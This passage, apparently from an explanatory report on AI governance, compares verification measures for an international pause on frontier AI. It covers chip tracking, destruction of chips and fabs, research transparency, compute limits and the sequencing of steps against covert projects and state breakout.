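| Searches and challenge inspections | Partial: small sites look ordinary | Partial: a state can conceal sites and refuse entry | No help: nothing is hidden |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Strong: insiders can go to the police | Partial: disclosure may take years | Partial: may reveal preparations |
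| Research restrictions | Partial: small groups are hard to notice | Partial: inspectors may not enter classified laboratories | Partial: the state starts with weaker methods |
| Lower compute limits | Partial: cover smaller runs but add sites | No help: the project is illegal under any limit | Partial: permitted models are weaker |
| Destroying chips and closing fabs | Partial: a few surviving chips may be enough | Partial: chips are hard to replace, but rivals have fewer too | Strong: rebuilding could take a decade |
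| Limits on sales of chip-making machines | No help: private groups do not build fabs | Partial: hinder a secret fab but leave existing chips | Partial: slow the later build-up |
| Sanctions and sabotage | No help: the police can act instead | Partial: possible only after discovery | Partial: slow, or risky against a nuclear power |

No measure is strong against all three routes, and only destruction is strong against an overt breakout. The ratings cover each measure separately, although several measures make another route easier.

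### Gathering chips or destroying them

Moving chips into a few monitored sites makes hidden training harder, but a government that later breaks out can seize everything in them. Plan A would let the stock of chips grow for years. Forethought argues that if the agreement then failed, AI could improve itself much faster than if there had never been an agreement. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start this process, and each might start it for fear that another would do so first.

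How much this matters depends on how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. Forethought reasons that if a race were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept AI from rapidly improving itself, the stockpile would create a new danger.

Plan A's safeguard of placing each country's data centres within its rival's reach creates another danger. A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could start the mutual destruction of data centres to gain an advantage. Governments might also misjudge when to act, because evidence of a dangerous advance in AI might consist of disputed expert opinion, whereas radar can detect a nuclear missile after launch.

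*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, proposes instead getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement with inspections. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. At that price, paying double for the roughly one million chips that researchers have not traced would cost about $80 billion if they were all H100s. The offer might tempt private holders, but it would have little effect on a state that was hiding chips for strategic reasons. It would also encourage people to buy new chips to sell to the government, unless production had already stopped.

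In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic proposes that governments also destroy the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment that makes them, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. The critic expects that rebuilding the industry and training leading models would then take 10 to 20 years, giving governments enough time to revive the agreement if it failed. The critic also trusts governments more to control physical objects than to control algorithms.

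One of Plan A's authors replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about a hidden project with 100,000 chips, because destroying everyone else's chips would raise that project's share of the total. If 1% of the world's chips are hidden, destroying 90% of the rest raises the hidden share to about 9%, and destroying 99% raises it to about half.

The hidden chips would do no more computing than before, so how much this matters depends on what governments fear. A government that fears a rival's superiority has to care about the rival's share of computing power, while one that fears losing control of superintelligence has more reason to care about how soon anyone could build it. A hidden project would probably take longer to build it without lawful research to copy.

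The two sides also disagree about how to use the extra years. Plan A would use increasingly capable AI to help with safety research, and a defender of the plan says that a deal under which AI hardly advanced would bring much less benefit. The critic thinks that dismantling would probably prevent a new race for a very long time, during which the world might change as much as Europe has since 1926, becoming more democratic and peaceful. But dismantling would be more expensive. The critic guesses that it would cause a stock-market crash two to three times as large as Plan A would.

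Freezing the number of chips is a compromise that stops the declared stock from growing without increasing a hidden project's share of the total. One participant in the discussion thinks tight limits on chip supply could provide an extra 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving.

Forethought leans towards starting with a freeze but acknowledges two drawbacks. Progress would have to come from software, which leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Developers might also find it harder to understand their models. With fewer chips, they may have to use smaller models that reason in a form people cannot read, instead of very large models that reason in readable text.

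### Open research and secret research

Plan A's principle of total research transparency would let almost anyone see what AI researchers see, such as training code and model designs, and repeat their experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay private. An evaluator at METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, explains the appeal on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

When METR prepared a report on risks at four AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, and the companies could remove information from the published version. For months, only a few METR employees could see and discuss everything. Under full transparency, outsiders could examine the training process directly. Researchers at rival companies would make especially good inspectors because they understand the work and have an incentive to report violations. With so many people watching, regulators could rely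 more on broad principles instead of having to anticipate every way around a rule.

These benefits apply only to declared research, since a hidden project would publish nothing. But publication could make all three routes easier, because private groups, secret state laboratories and states planning a breakout could all use the published methods. In Plan A's scenario, the American and Chinese presidents eventually agree to ban the 2031 technique for AI that learns on the job, but by then companies and nonprofits around the world have seen it. The AI Futures Project itself writes that such a discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

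Openness offers some protection against an overt breakout. If every government knows the same published methods, those methods give a state that leaves the agreement no advantage over its rivals, so they can respond in kind. This does little to reassure a government that sees the race itself as the main danger.

Publication may also reveal too little. The critic who favours dismantling imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that its model seems more intelligent but cannot fully reconstruct what the company did. By the time American officials have discussed it with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the technique.

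A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion would reserve advanced methods for researchers with security clearances. As evidence that such rules can work, the commenter cites American limits on publishing military radar research since the Second World War, and also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic built on Google's published work on the transformer. One of Plan A's authors replies that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks, but is still open to them if governments are willing and can limit the harm.

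Enforcing secrecy would take a large inspection system of its own. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising mechanisms for checking compliance with research restrictions. They cover the search for covert projects, the monitoring of high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips, and the wider spread of dangerous technology.

Governments could instead give auditors access to research that the public cannot see. The METR evaluator expects a more limited system like this, because full transparency would make companies give up extremely valuable trade secrets and lose the United States much of its lead over China. Auditors would notice less than the whole field could, and they might leak or misuse what they learned. But governments have a good reason to start with auditors, because they can publish a method later if secrecy proves harmful but cannot withdraw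 it once it is public.

### Lower limits and more sites

A low limit on training runs works only if undeclared clusters are small too, and each reduction in the cluster limit makes it apply to more owners. By the estimates given earlier, up to about 1,300 data centres have enough power for 10,000 H100s, but 10,000 to 30,000 have enough for 100 H100s. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, but inspectors may have to confirm that. A team that could make 1,000 visits a year would need one year to check 1,000 large sites and 20 years to check 20,000 small ones.

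Low limits on computing hardware could help a state hide a secret programme. Inspectors who spend most of their time on universities and small firms have less time for a suspicious military site. Such limits also produce more minor breaches, such as a laboratory that buys one server too many. If foreign intelligence then finds undeclared chips, the government can more plausibly blame a careless owner.

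Raising the limits leaves inspectors with fewer sites to watch, but it also lets lawful developers build stronger models, which shortens the breakout time.

Negotiators may have little choice but to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Barnett expects control through chips to become infeasible if a single consumer chip becomes enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* warns that governments might drift towards mass surveillance as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. Its proposal would require surveillance of people who had worked in the chip industry, but not of the whole population.

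Monitoring large sites also raises privacy concerns. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, most AI work would pass through monitored data centres, and a critic warns that governments could easily read what people asked AI to do. A co-author replies that the plan would still work even if a much larger share of AI use were private. But more private use would make it harder to stop a secret project from using lawful models for its research.

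### Whether arms control can count and cap AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general industrial capability. People can use one model for legal work, phishing and protein design on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in any inventory. Countries compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspections and ceilings cannot control any of these. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

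Their political objection is that the United States would obey an agreement because its legal system enforces treaties, while China would cheat. They also point to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. The same could happen under an agreement that attracts members by offering them chips or research.

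The argument about uses is correct but does not apply to every kind of limit. A ban on large training runs takes effect before a model exists, so nobody has to classify what the model does. A ceiling on chips also limits chip time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run.

Chips are also unusually easy to count for an industrial input, because there are only about 20 million frontier AI chips and only a few factories make them. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute, because combining many small ones wastes much of their computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

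Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also requires knowing where chips go, because they want the United States and its allies to deny chips, chip-making tools and cloud access to China and other adversaries. They concede that current enforcement is weak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Stricter controls could help a later agreement by keeping chips from spreading, but they would also encourage China to build its own supply chain.

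The objection is stronger where an agreement depends on weights, algorithms or skills, which nobody can count. Better algorithms also make an accurate chip count less informative, because a violator can do more with each chip. The objection applies more to Plan A than to the MIRI draft, because Plan A would allow powerful models to be used throughout the economy and would have to monitor what they did.

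Under either plan, a count would reassure other governments only if they could check it. They may have limited time to set up these checks. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over the main supply bottlenecks has a half-life of five to ten years.

### The order of steps

Some measures can wait until governments agree to a pause, but others have to start earlier. Barnett examines 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

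| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; much more efficient kinds of AI; the training or release of catastrophically dangerous models; the release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; more chip producers; better distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
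| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

A government that refuses inspections can later change its mind, but by then more untracked chips may be in use, which is much harder to undo. Those chips make further progress in algorithms and distributed training more dangerous. Barnett finds no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early, with measures that cost relatively little.

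Governments need to track new chips before a pause begins. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a registry that starts six months late misses new chips with as much computing power as all the chips that existed six months earlier. Controls on chip-making machines should also start before the pause, because a registry is easier to run when there are few factories.

Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to find, but a state could seize more computing power in a breakout.

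Existing clusters should be next, preferably before governments announce a date for the pause, since an announcement gives owners a reason to hide chips. Scher and colleagues would reach their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, as past arms control has done. This would let governments act before they were ready to accept a full pause. But a slow process gives violators time to prepare, so the early stages should include a count of chips. Barnett suggests governments could begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their latest models can do.

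Monitoring technology has to be ready on the first day of a pause if data centres are to keep running. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology Plan A relies on would take one to two years to prepare. Without it, governments might have to shut down their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they are off. Governments should also agree beforehand on how to settle disputes and punish violations, because there may be no time to negotiate during a breakout.

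Governments also need a way to decide when to begin a pause. Barnett recommends requiring AI companies to report their chip stocks, safety incidents and models' capabilities. Governments could also station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants.

If governments choose to destroy chips, they should do it last. Destroying declared chips before searching for hidden ones would raise the share of remaining chips that are hidden, and a state could soon replace the destroyed chips if its fabs were still running. A better order is to track new chips, find the old ones, stop production and then reduce the stock. Once production stopped, the stock would also shrink on its own as chips wore out.

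Governments cannot postpone this choice indefinitely. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* warns that dismantling becomes less effective as chips and chip-making technology spread and downloadable models improve.

Delay could also widen what a pause has to cover. As long as existing models are safe enough for people to use freely, inspectors mainly have to control training. Barnett argues that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.
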